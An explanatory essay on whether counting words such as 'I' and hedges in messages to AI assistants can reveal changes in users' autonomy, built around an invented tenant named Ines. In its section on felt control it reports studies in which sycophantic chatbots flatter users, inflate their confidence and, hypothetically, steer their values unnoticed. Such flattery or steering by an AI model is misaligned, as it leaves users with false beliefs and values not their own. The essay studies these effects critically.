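# Measuring users' autonomy from the words they write to AI assistants

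## What is to be measured, and the inference from words to autonomy

A linguistic marker is a countable feature of text that researchers take as a sign of a psychological state. Common examples are how often a writer uses "I", hedges such as "maybe" or "I think", and the passive voice. Software such as LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) automates the counting by reporting what share of a text's words falls into each of the program's dictionary categories. Some researchers hope to use such counts on the messages people type to AI assistants to learn whether repeated use weakens or strengthens users' autonomy, meaning the extent to which they judge and act from values and reasons they endorse as their own. These messages already exist, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. But psychologists did most of the groundwork on essays, social media posts and interviews, and they were often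 studying states other than autonomy.

Ines, an invented user who rents a flat, starts using an assistant for her letters in January. Her first message about a rent increase reads: "I think I should maybe refuse this, but I'm not sure I can. Could you look at my letter and tell me if I sound too harsh?" In April she types: "Reply to landlord. Increase is refused. Firm, one page, needs to be sent today." The April message has none of the hedges or seven first-person words in the January message, and it adds two passives.

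A worried observer thinks Ines has stopped taking part in her own decisions, because her April message contains a refusal but doesn't say who is refusing. A hopeful observer sees a tenant who has stopped apologising. Or Ines may have changed only in learning that short orders produce usable letters. Observers need to say which fact about Ines is in dispute before they can choose between these readings.

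### Five things that might have changed

COSMIN, an international group that sets standards for health questionnaires, advises researchers to define what they want to measure before they pick an instrument, and points out that even "disability" has several competing definitions (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2016, *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*). "Agency" and "autonomy" are at least as loosely defined.

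Self-efficacy is psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can carry out a given task themselves. Imperial College London's *What is self-efficacy?* quotes his advice to word items as "can do" rather than "will do", because "will" expresses an intention, and to fit each scale to one domain. A person might trust themselves with a spreadsheet but not with a letter. The General Self-Efficacy Scale measures a broad, stable sense of competence. It has ten items on a four-point scale, with totals from 10 to 40, as described in the National Cancer Institute's *Self-Efficacy*. Work on AI tends to need a quicker, narrower measure. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had people write an essay with a language model and rate, before each new prompt, how confident they were that they could finish the task alone.

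Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, what happens. The usual questionnaire, from *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017), has 13 statements, including "I am the author of my actions" and "Nothing I do is actually voluntary". In a sample of 408 Israeli adults, the absolute correlations between its two subscales and the parts of general self-efficacy ranged from 0.27 to 0.43. So sense of agency and self-efficacy overlap, but a person can feel in control of an action and still expect it to fail.

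Self-determination theory, the best-developed psychological account of autonomy, treats it as a basic need. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), a review in that tradition, traces the word to regulation by the self and contrasts it with regulation that a person does not endorse. A person can take advice, even all of it, and still be autonomous in this sense, as long as she agrees with what she is doing. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* uses 24 items to measure autonomy, competence and relatedness (closeness to other people). Competence, the need closest to self-efficacy, is separate from autonomy, so under the theory a person can lose one and keep the other. The scale measures only whether people *feel* that they act freely.

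Sense of power is a person's perceived capacity to influence others and make decisions in social situations. *It's All About Power*, a German validation study, names the eight-item Personal Sense of Power Scale as the established measure. One item is "If I want to, I get to make the decisions." *A two-factor scale of perceived power* objects that someone can score high on this scale because others listen to her, yet be unable to resist their influence. This objection applies with some force to a user whose assistant does whatever she asks.

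Unlike the other four, situational disempowerment concerns how things turn out for a person, regardless of how she feels. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that she holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically hers, or acts against her own values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the trees. Or she might value the forest but run short of time and let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position. Sharma and colleagues offer no questionnaire to measure this, and it is hard to see how one would work, since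 people cannot report which of their beliefs are false. Transcripts also seldom show a user's real values, so the researchers mostly rate disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment, whether or not it follows.

The literature on wording does not distinguish these notions. Simchon, Hadar and Gilead (2023), in *A computational text analysis investigation*, use "personal agency" to mean control over one's actions, control over outcomes and resources (including social power), and the belief that one has both. They compared the use of the passive voice by people who recalled having power over others and people who recalled others having power over them, by Twitter users with many and few followers, and in posts inside and outside a depression forum. None of these comparisons was between people who act on their own values and people who do not.

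### Four tenants

Ines's case is easier to think about as four different women, each with the same landlord and the same assistant.

The confident tenant is sure that her rent increase is illegal. She suspected it was and the assistant agreed, but the increase is legal. The tenant who lost a skill can no longer write formal letters herself, though every letter she sends says what she means. The hesitant tenant asks three times whether she is being unreasonable, reads the answers, disagrees with one of them, and makes up her own mind. The expert is a retired housing lawyer who could write the letter in ten minutes but would rather spend the time in the garden.

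| Tenant | Self-efficacy for the letter | Sense of agency | Autonomy | Sense of power | Situational disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, with a false belief | High | High | High, as she feels it | High | High |
| Lost a skill, keeps her values | Low | High | High | Little changed | Low |
| Hesitant, decides for herself | Low | Middling | High | Low | Low |
| Expert who delegates | High | High | High | High | Low |

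Some of these entries could change. Sharma and colleagues compare harmless deskilling to losing the ability to navigate by the stars once GPS exists, but say that losing a skill is disempowering when a person needs it to see accurately, to judge, or to act on her values. If the second tenant can no longer read a lease, she cannot catch a draft that concedes something she meant to refuse, and her "Low" in the last column becomes "High". The expert faces the same risk to a lesser degree. Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference harmful in itself, but the person in the forest example sent a comment that was not her own even though she had every capacity she needed.

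The confident tenant's autonomy is debatable. She endorses her reason for refusing, and if endorsement is enough for autonomy, hers is intact and only her information is bad. If autonomy also requires that she would stand by the reason after learning how she came to hold it, she has lost some. Sharma and colleagues avoid the dispute by listing false belief as a separate harm, which allows a person to be fully authentic and still badly deceived.

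### What a good measure has to do

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a set of tests for proposed measures, such as the rate of "I" as a measure of any column in that table. *Measuring what matters in healthcare* (Swan, Speyer and colleagues, 2023) explains these tests plainly.

Reliability is the stability of a score across occasions or raters when the thing measured has not changed. A program that counts the word "I" in the same message twice will get the same number both times, but that agreement means little by itself. Swan and colleagues warn that reliability is not evidence of validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it captures.

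Criterion validity is agreement with the best available measure of the same thing, a "gold standard". More loosely, it also covers agreement with outcomes the measure should predict. The evidence the National Cancer Institute lists for the General Self-Efficacy Scale includes studies of cardiac patients in which self-efficacy before surgery predicted recovery over the next half year. No gold standard exists for autonomy. The obvious candidate is a questionnaire on felt autonomy, but the confident tenant would score high on it.

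Where there is no gold standard, researchers instead test construct validity by checking whether scores relate to other things as theory predicts. Tapal and colleagues, for example, predicted and found only modest overlap between sense of agency and related ideas such as locus of control, the belief that one's outcomes depend on oneself.

Sensitivity to change, which COSMIN calls responsiveness, is the test that matters most for Ines. It requires a person's score to change when her true state does. Researchers check this by measuring the same people repeatedly and correlating the change in the new measure with the change in a trusted one. COSMIN counts a correlation of 0.70 as sufficient. The smallest change that can be distinguished from measurement error should also be smaller than the smallest change that matters to the person. A measure can rank people well and still fail this test. The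 Sense of Agency Scale is designed to measure stable beliefs, and people's scores on its subscales correlated at 0.78 and 0.74 with their scores two months later. That stability is good in a trait questionnaire, but it makes the scale poorly suited to measuring how Ines changed between January and April.

### The inference in five premises

To get from Ines's April message to a conclusion about her autonomy, one has to accept all of the following.

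1. Losing autonomy lowers a person's felt ability or felt control.
2. Felt ability or control shows in the rates of certain words.
3. The relation between feeling and wording, which researchers found mostly in essays, posts and interviews, also holds in messages to a chatbot.
4. When one person's word rates change over time, the change reflects a change in that felt state, and the assistant caused it.
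5. The relation holds across languages and social groups.

Premise 2 requires knowing whether a word goes with more autonomy or less, as well as that the two are linked. For "I", the direction is unclear. Simchon and colleagues note that a person who says "I" a lot may be presenting herself as the cause of events, or may be showing the self-focus that goes with depression and a *reduced* sense of agency, and they declined to predict which effect would be stronger. The second of the two claims in premise 4 would be hard to establish even with a perfect measure, because Ines's landlord, job and health also changed in those three months.

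Chaining links of this kind also weakens the inference. As a hypothetical example, autonomy might correlate with felt control at 0.5, and felt control with a word rate at 0.2. If the relations are linear and autonomy affects wording only through felt control, the correlation between autonomy and the word rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The word rate would then account for one percent of the variation in autonomy.

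### Does losing autonomy lower felt ability or control?

Premises 2 to 5 depend on evidence about language. The four tenants already give some reason to doubt premise 1, which is not about language.

The confident tenant is the clearest problem, and an experiment has found similar cases. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people played a guessing game with a chatbot. Players saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the hidden rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received a new triple from the chatbot. Of the players whose triples came from a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those with the unmodified chatbot. Yet the unmodified chatbot raised players'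 confidence about as much as versions instructed to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with or flatter the player.

Batista and Griffiths's explanation does not assume that the player is vain. A player who guesses "add two each time" and receives 8-10-12 treats it as new evidence. Following Bayes' rule, she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis, P(h), by P(d | h), the probability of the new example d under that hypothesis. This is correct if the true rule generates d, but circular if the chatbot picks d to suit her guess. They prove that in the circular case the expected value of P(h | d), averaged over the players' guesses and the examples that follow from them, is P(h). The players as a group therefore learn nothing, even though each becomes more confident in her first guess.

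A game about even numbers that takes about five minutes is very different from a tenancy dispute, and confidence in an answer is not the same as belief in one's own ability. Other experiments close part of the gap. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 people. Participants whom outside judges would consider in the wrong rated themselves more in the right after a sycophantic response than after a non-sycophantic one. In the first experiment, the non-sycophantic response agreed with the judges. Batista and Griffiths also cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more intelligent after brief talks with an agreeable model, which is close to a rise in belief in their own ability.

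Rising confidence is not a reliable warning sign of lost autonomy either, because people seem to leave conversations with AI assistants surer of themselves whether their judgment got better or worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to an ordinary and measurably sycophantic model raised people's confidence and, where a question had a right answer, their accuracy too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between an assistant told to be objective and one told to flatter.

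A defender of premise 1 can fairly answer that, on the narrow definition, the confident tenant lost accuracy but kept her autonomy, so she is no counterexample. But this answer leaves out the most worrying users, and it does not help with the person whom an assistant nudges into ranking the economy above the forest. Her values themselves changed without her noticing, so there is no reason to expect her felt control to fall. Premise 1 looks sound for losses that people notice, such as finding that they can no longer write the letter or that they keep doing what the assistant suggests against their own wishes. Park and colleagues found that people's belief in their own ability generally fell over the course of writing an essay with a model. The premise has little support for losses that people do not notice.

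Under premise 1, people who lose autonomy feel less able. Anyone monitoring Ines's messages would have to infer the reverse, that a person who feels less able has lost autonomy. The tenant who lost a skill and the hesitant tenant both feel less able, but neither has lost any autonomy. If users like them are common and real losses are rare, most alarms would be false even if premise 1 had no exceptions.

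Only the expert's feelings match her situation. She feels able and in control, and she has lost nothing. But her message to the assistant might well read "Reply to landlord. Increase is refused."

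## How word counting works and how accurate it is

To score a text, LIWC splits it into words, looks each word up in its dictionaries, counts the matches for each dictionary, and divides each count by the total number of words. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words and 10 words about affiliation (closeness to others) scores 5.0% and 1.0%.

A dictionary here is a list of words that the program's makers think belong together. LIWC-22, the current version, has more than 100 of them. Many entries are stems. The manual for the 2015 version, LIWC (2018), gives the example "hungr*", which matches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest". A word can be in several dictionaries ("celebrate" counts towards both positive emotion and achievement). Some dictionaries also contain others; for example, every anger word is also a negative emotion word.

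LIWC calculates its four summary scores differently, using a proprietary formula to combine several word categories into a percentile from 1 to 99. One of them, Clout, seems well suited to studying power because it is meant to measure the relative status, confidence or leadership that people display when they write or talk. LIWC may give no summary score for very short texts, such as a message that contains only the word "Stop."

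### Ines's messages, scored by hand

In January, Ines wrote, "I think I should maybe refuse this, but I'm not sure I can. Could you look at my letter and tell me if I sound too harsh?" That is 27 words, counting "I'm" as one. Her April message, which begins "Reply to landlord", has 14. Suppose a small dictionary of tentative words contains only "maybe", "perhaps", "if" and the stem "seem*".

| Category | January | April |
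|---|---|---|
| First-person singular (I, I'm, my, me) | 7 of 27 = 25.9% | 0 |
| All personal pronouns (adds "you") | 8 of 27 = 29.6% | 0 |
| All pronouns (adds "this") | 9 of 27 = 33.3% | 0 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "if") | 2 of 27 = 7.4% | 0 |

The pronoun counts are right, but the tentative count has two errors. It includes the "if" in "tell me if I sound too harsh", which means "whether" and isn't a hedge. It also misses Ines's plainest expression of doubt, "I'm not sure", which a dictionary of certainty words would count as certainty if it included "sure". Dictionaries can store whole phrases to catch cases like this, and LIWC-22 has some, but somebody has to think of each phrase in advance.

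The percentages are also less stable for short texts. A single "I" in the April message would raise its first-person score from 0 to 6.7%. LIWC's developers advise some scepticism about any text with fewer than 25 to 50 words. Ines's January message just clears the lower limit, and her April message is well below it.

### The case for counting small words

The usual defence of word counting starts from function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and conjunctions. *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis* (Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues, 2021) reports that English has fewer than 200 common function words, yet they make up more than half of the words people use. In the paper's collection of Facebook posts by 65,896 people, 500 words drawn at random contained 56 pronouns but only 11 words of negative emotion. A pronoun rate is therefore much steadier than an emotion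 rate in a text of the same length. People also choose function words mostly without thinking, which makes these words hard to adjust deliberately to make an impression.

Cindy Chung and James Pennebaker, who helped to develop this approach, hold that words carry psychological information "over and above their literal meaning". On that view, it hardly matters that Ines's "if" meant "whether", as long as people who write "if" a lot differ from people who don't. This is a reasonable position, but it makes the argument depend entirely on correlations between word rates and how people feel.

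A second defence is that mistakes average out. LIWC counts "mad" as an anger word even in "he's mad for her", where it doesn't mean angry. The program's makers reply that a happy writer will usually use several other positive words and few angry ones, so the text as a whole still gets a sensible score. They add that results are far more reliable for a text of 10,000 words than for one of 100.

A larger sample helps when the mistakes are random. But suppose people write "if" for "whether" mainly when they ask for feedback, and Ines asks for more feedback in March than in February. Her tentative score will rise even though she hedges no more than before, and a larger sample will only make the false rise look more certain.

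The LIWC manual also lists Cronbach's alpha for each category, a measure of internal consistency that reflects how far people who use one word in the category tend to use the others. Questionnaires often have a high alpha because they ask much the same thing in several ways. Writers have no reason to repeat themselves, since someone who has just written "maybe" doesn't need "perhaps". A low alpha is therefore less of a problem for a word list than for a questionnaire, though a high alpha would still not show that the list is valid.

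### Does the program count the right words?

Hunter and Grant (2025), in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, checked the program's accuracy by hand. They took posts by eight users of a white nationalist forum, 2,771 words in all, and corrected the spelling, as the LIWC manual requires. Then they ran LIWC-22, reviewed its matches in 15 categories, and looked for words it had missed.

They reported precision, the share of the program's matches that belong in the category, and recall, the share of words belonging in the category that the program found. The table gives their results for the categories most closely related to agency, and for anger, which had the lowest recall.

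| Category | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 230 | 1 | 0 | 99.6% | 100% |
| All pronouns | 325 | 60 | 10 | 84.4% | 97.0% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 139 | 141 | 1 | 49.6% | 99.3% |
| Cognition | 399 | 6 | 52 | 98.5% | 88.5% |
| Power | 61 | 3 | 73 | 95.3% | 45.5% |
| Anger | 10 | 0 | 14 | 100% | 41.7% |

Most errors in the grammatical categories were wrong matches. LIWC doesn't identify a word's part of speech, so it counts "be" as an auxiliary (a helping verb) even in "it should be about having a rebellious attitude", where "be" is the main verb. This mistake accounted for all but one of the 141 wrong auxiliaries. Many of the wrong pronouns were "that" used as a conjunction, as in "we can merely hope that it will not go unnoticed". Counting "is" and "was" to find passives would have the same problem, because it would count "the increase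 is illegal" as well as "the increase is refused".

Most errors in the psychological categories came from words missing from the lists. The power dictionary includes "battle" but not "fight", and "loser" but not "lost". Some misses came from the phrases that LIWC-22 added. For example, the program counts "you mean" as a single cognition phrase, so it no longer counts the "you" as a social word.

Hunter and Grant did not check tentative words separately from Cognition, the broader category that includes them, which could score well even if LIWC identifies tentative words poorly. The near-perfect score for personal pronouns shows only that LIWC finds them, and doesn't establish what they measure.

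Eight people from one extremist forum are a poor basis for estimating error rates elsewhere, and Hunter and Grant don't claim otherwise. They argue that a small sample can reveal a fault in the program, even though it could not have shown that the program was accurate. The recall figure for anger is especially imprecise because it is based on only 24 words. If those words were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 61%. Hunter and Grant also had to use some judgment in deciding which words the program *should* have counted, and they wrote down rules to try to keep those decisions consistent.

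The causes of the errors are a better guide than the error rates to which errors to expect in messages to an assistant. "Be" and "have" serve as main verbs in all English writing, so the errors with auxiliaries should occur there too. The missed anger and power words depend more on what people on that forum talk about. A tenant writing about her rent would use different words, which the lists might cover better or worse.

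### How many words it takes to see a change

Even if a program counts every word correctly, the rate it measures has sampling error. Any batch of Ines's messages gives only a rough estimate of how often she tends to say "I". Assuming each word is independent of the others, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is her true rate and n is the number of words she writes. With p at 5% and 100 words, this is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. Her measured rate could then easily fall anywhere between 1% and 9%, even if her true rate stayed the same.

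Comparing two periods takes more text, because both readings are uncertain. The usual formula for the number of words needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after. The 1.96 sets the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change that is really there. For a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the answer is about 31,000 words in each period. Larger changes need much less.

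| True rise | Words needed in each period | Messages of 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,000 | 1,560 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 | 410 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 110 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 22 |

Someone who sends ten such messages a day would need about five months to fill one period in the first row.

These figures are also too low, because words in the same message are not independent. A message about Ines's worries may contain seven first-person words, while the next, about a spreadsheet formula, may contain none. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of words in a message and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20-word messages and an illustrative, modest ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the 31,000 words to about 61,000.

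Ines's change was much larger, from 25.9% to zero. If her seven first-person words had fallen at random among the 41 words of the two messages, all seven would have landed in the January message about 4% of the time. That is just under the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, and the calculation treats the words as independent, which they aren't.

An assistant's provider could overcome the shortage of text by pooling many users. A hundred thousand people would quickly write 31,000 words, and even a small shift in their average rate would be clear. But the result would describe the group and wouldn't be a reliable measure of Ines. It could also contain error that doesn't average out, because a change in the tasks people bring to the assistant could shift the average by itself.

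### What word rates reveal about people

With enough text, word rates correlate weakly with what people report about themselves. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022), a meta-analysis of 31 samples with 85,724 people, compared 52 LIWC word categories with the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Each self-reported trait's strongest correlation with any word category was between 0.08 and 0.14 in size. Together, the 52 categories explained an average of 5.1% of the variance in self-reported traits.

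Replacing the 0.2 in the hypothetical chain from autonomy to felt control to wording with 0.14 reduces the variation in autonomy that the word rate accounts for from one percent to about half a percent. The correlations might well be weaker in chat messages, since they were mostly stronger in longer texts. According to the supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, one sample averaged about 115,000 words per person, although another averaged only 43.

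The supplement also reports results separately for function words and content words. Nine categories of function words explained 1.3% of the variance in self-reported traits, while 37 categories of content words explained 3.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair because there are far more content categories, but it counts against the argument that function words are the revealing ones. Function words seem to be easy to measure reliably but not very informative about personality.

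*Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) reports that LIWC scores added little stable predictive value when researchers used language to classify people as depressed or not. Depression is closer to a passing state than personality is, so this finding gives little encouragement that word counts would detect a recent loss of control more clearly than they detect a stable trait. The paper recommends using the scores to describe how depression shows in a given collection of texts, and warns against treating them as markers that hold in every setting.

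Word rates predicted other people's ratings of a person's traits much better than the person's own ratings. When Koutsoumpis and colleagues used observers' ratings, the strongest correlations rose to between 0.18 and 0.39, and the word categories explained 38.5% of the variance.

Some of this gap may be an artefact. The observer results come from five samples with 1,637 people, and the estimates are imprecise. For example, the correlation between swearing and observer-rated agreeableness was −0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to −0.07. The headline percentages also include a correction for unreliable personality ratings, which raised the observer figure more. Without it, the comparison is 24.2% against 3.8%. Chance doesn't explain much of the gap, because an ordinary regression with 51 word categories and 1,637 people would explain only about 3% of the variance if the words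 were unrelated to personality.

The most likely explanation is that observers form their impressions partly from the words. Someone who barely knows a person has to judge her by what she says and how she says it, whereas she can draw on a lifetime of memories to rate herself. In the two studies that allowed a direct comparison, self-ratings and observer ratings hardly agreed. Their average correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.16 across the five traits, though agreement was better in the smaller study, which used six raters per person. Some kinds of words even correlated with the two ratings in opposite directions. People who used more tentative words rated themselves as slightly *less* conscientious (−0.06), but observers rated such people as *more* conscientious (0.13). Frequent use of "I" correlated with low emotional stability in both kinds of rating, but much more strongly in the observers'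 ratings.

The observers may have been right where people were wrong about themselves. Self-reports can be mistaken, as the confident tenant's would be. But premise 2 is about how able and in control people feel, and a person's own account is the closest thing we have to a criterion for a feeling. The 5.1% is therefore the more relevant of the two figures, even though it concerns personality rather than self-efficacy or sense of agency.

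The gap can also mislead researchers validating a new marker. If judges read chat messages and rate how powerless each writer sounds, hedges might predict their ratings well. But judges who saw only the messages would have used the hedges to make their ratings, so the agreement would be weak evidence of how the writers felt.

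## First-person pronouns

I-talk is the rate at which someone uses first-person singular words (I, me, my). Ines's I-talk fell to zero between her January and April messages.

"I" can present the self as the one who acts, as in "I refused the increase", or as an object of worry, as in "I don't know why I can't do this". On the first reading, the fall in Ines's use of "I" is bad for her autonomy, because she may have stopped seeing herself as the person who decides. On the second, it is good, or at least a relief, because she may be worrying less about herself.

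Ines's January message contains both uses. In "I should maybe refuse this" and "I can", the pronoun goes with something she might do. She uses the other five first-person words to express doubts, ask for help, or refer to her letter and how she sounds in it.

Which use dominates seems to depend on what people are writing about. *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder* compared the memories of depressed and healthy people. The two groups used first-person pronouns about equally often overall, but healthy people said "I" more when describing positive memories, and depressed people said it more when describing negative ones.

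### Distress

Most research on I-talk concerns depression. The usual explanation for the link is that depressed people get stuck thinking about themselves and so say "I" more often. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, combined 21 studies with 3,758 people and found a correlation of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). The many unpublished results they included showed much the same correlation as the published ones, so journals' preference for positive findings probably doesn't explain the link.

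Allison Tackman, Matthias Mehl and colleagues then pooled data on 4,754 people from six labs in the United States and Germany, in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2018). Their preregistered analysis found a correlation of 0.10 between I-talk and depression. The link isn't specific to depression, because I-talk correlated similarly with negative emotionality, a general tendency to become anxious, angry or sad. The link between depression and I-talk shrank substantially when the researchers held negative emotionality constant, but the link between negative emotionality and I-talk did not shrink substantially when they held depression constant.

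The correlation with depression appeared when people wrote or spoke about personal matters, their identity or their passing thoughts, but not when the task was impersonal. In Blue's *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress* (2018), a university news article, Tackman gives a recent breakup as an example of a personal topic and describing a picture as an example of an impersonal task.

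This makes Ines's two messages hard to compare. In January she wrote about herself and her doubts, and in April she gave instructions for a letter. If the April message counts as impersonal, the drop in her I-talk to zero is no evidence that she has calmed down, because I-talk doesn't indicate distress in that kind of writing.

A correlation of 0.10 is also of little use for judging individuals. If I-talk and depression both follow a normal distribution, about 13% of the tenth of people who say "I" most would be among the most depressed tenth, compared with 10% if the two were unrelated. According to Mehl's figures, also in Blue's article, an average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, of which about 1,400, or 9%, are first-person singular pronouns. People prone to distress may say 2,000 of these pronouns a day. Ines's 26% in January is far above both, probably because she was asking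 for help with a problem of her own in a very short message.

Tølbøll (2019), in *Linguistic features in depression*, reports larger effects: a correlation of 0.19 with the severity of depression, and a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between depressed people and healthy controls. Even with that difference, a randomly chosen depressed person would use more first-person pronouns than a randomly chosen control only about 62% of the time. Tølbøll's pronoun analyses drew on fewer people (1,842), and asking colleagues for unpublished studies yielded only two more papers, so the estimates may be somewhat high. Tølbøll found no difference between written and spoken tasks. This doesn't contradict Tackman and colleagues, because writing and speech can both be personal, as in a diary and a therapy session.

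For monitoring, it would help to know whether I-talk tracks a person's state over time. Zimmermann, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *First-person Pronoun Use in Spoken Language*, followed 29 inpatients with depression. I-talk had no significant relation to the patients' symptoms at the time, but it predicted their symptoms about eight months later, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial level of depression. I-talk might therefore help predict who will recover slowly rather than show how someone feels today, though a result from 29 patients may well not hold up. The effect came mainly from "me" and "my", whereas Tackman and colleagues found no link between depression and "my" in a sample more than 160 times as large.

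The setting most like a conversation with an assistant is *krisenchat*, a German service where children and young people type messages to counsellors. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that users who wrote more first-person singular pronouns were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms. So the link can hold in short typed messages. But people go to a crisis service to talk about themselves, while many people use an assistant for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

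Self-doubt can also be severe without producing much I-talk, because people may address themselves as "you", as in "you'll never manage this". In *The inner critical voice among university students and patients with depression*, researchers had people put their self-criticism into words. "You" had the strongest positive correlation of any word category with their general level of self-criticism (0.24).

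### The failed link with narcissism

The idea that "I" expresses a strong, active self has been tested thoroughly once, in research on narcissism rather than autonomy. *The story of “I” tracking* (Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes a common intuition that people who say "I" a lot have an inflated and highly agentic view of themselves. If that is right, grandiose narcissists, who are arrogant and self-important, should say it more than most people.

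Raskin and Shaw (1988), in *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns*, asked 24 men and 24 women to talk for about five minutes on any topic and then gave them personality questionnaires. Those who scored higher on narcissism used more first-person singular pronouns and fewer first-person plural ones.

Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015) did not replicate the finding in a larger study, *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*. They examined 4,811 people from five labs, using five measures of narcissism, in English and German, and across private, public, personal and impersonal tasks. They first reported an overall correlation of 0.02 and later corrected it to 0.01. They found no correlation for "I", "me" or "my" taken separately, or in any of the contexts. James Pennebaker, who did much to popularise pronoun counting, co-wrote the paper.

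Vulnerable narcissism, which involves insecurity and sensitivity to criticism, does have a weak link with I-talk. In *Notes from the Underground*, Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues traced that link to the overlap between vulnerable narcissism and neuroticism, the personality trait closest to negative emotionality. They also combined the available research on several states and traits. The table compares their estimates with the corrected figure for grandiose narcissism.

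| State or trait | Correlation with I-talk |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.15 |
| Rumination (dwelling on negative thoughts) | 0.14 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.12 |
| Depression | 0.10 |
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.01 |

Everything that correlates positively with the use of "I" involves worry or distress, while narcissism, the one inflated view of the self, shows no correlation. This favours reading "I" as a sign of worry, but not decisively, because narcissism differs from an ordinary person's confidence that she can write a letter.

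The history also shows that markers that look obvious can be wrong. Carey and colleagues note that people strongly perceive I-talk as a sign of narcissism, even though the two are unrelated. In Language Log's *Could this really be the end?* (2015), the linguist Mark Liberman hoped their result would end claims about narcissism based on pronoun counts, but doubted that it would. Someone who concludes that Ines has stopped deciding for herself because she has stopped writing "I" is relying on the same kind of intuition, with less data than Raskin and Shaw had.

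### Rank

A third reading of "I", from research on status, is that its use depends on the writer's position relative to the reader. In five studies published as *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (2014), Ewa Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues concluded that people of higher rank attend more to others and less to themselves than people of lower rank do.

*The Powerless I*, Jess Love's article in The American Scholar, describes some of the study designs. In one study, researchers randomly chose a leader for each group. In another, they analysed real emails between people of unequal status, such as a student and her professor. Higher-status people used "I", "me" and "my" less, and "you" and "we" more. The explanation is that they can take their position for granted, whereas lower-status people spend more effort second-guessing themselves.

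Random assignment rules out the possibility that people who become leaders already talked that way, but it doesn't show that *feeling* powerful changed the leaders' pronouns. A leader has a different job from the rest of the group. She hands out tasks and asks for opinions, which takes a lot of "you" and "we", and she might do so without feeling powerful.

Love raises a related objection. Most research on language and status compares two ways of saying the same thing, such as "yes" and "yup". But "I" and "you" refer to different people, so anyone who wants to say something about herself has to use "I". A pronoun count may therefore measure what people need to talk about rather than their style. Pennebaker would reply that the pattern also appears when people aren't acting in a role. College applicants from wealthier backgrounds, for example, use fewer first-person pronouns in their admissions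 essays, though they may also have different things to write about.

Later attempts to find the pattern have given mixed results. *Academy Awards Speeches Reflect Social Status, Cinematic Roles, and Winning Expectations* (2018) found that directors referred to themselves less in acceptance speeches than actors did, and it treats actors as lower in status. But Oscar-winning actors are a poor example of low-status people. They also told more stories and spoke less analytically than the directors, which may explain some of the difference, since people use "I" when they tell stories about their own careers.

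Körner, Overbeck and colleagues (2023), in *The language of power*, measured sense of power itself, with the Personal Sense of Power Scale. In each of two studies, 200 German speakers wrote a short description of themselves, in general in the first study and at work in the second. Sense of power had correlations of 0.08 and 0.06 with first-person singular pronouns. Both are negligible, and Kacewicz and colleagues' work predicts negative correlations. In the second study, participants also reported on a separate questionnaire how much power they had at work, which is closer to rank, and this had a correlation of −0.02 with the same pronouns.

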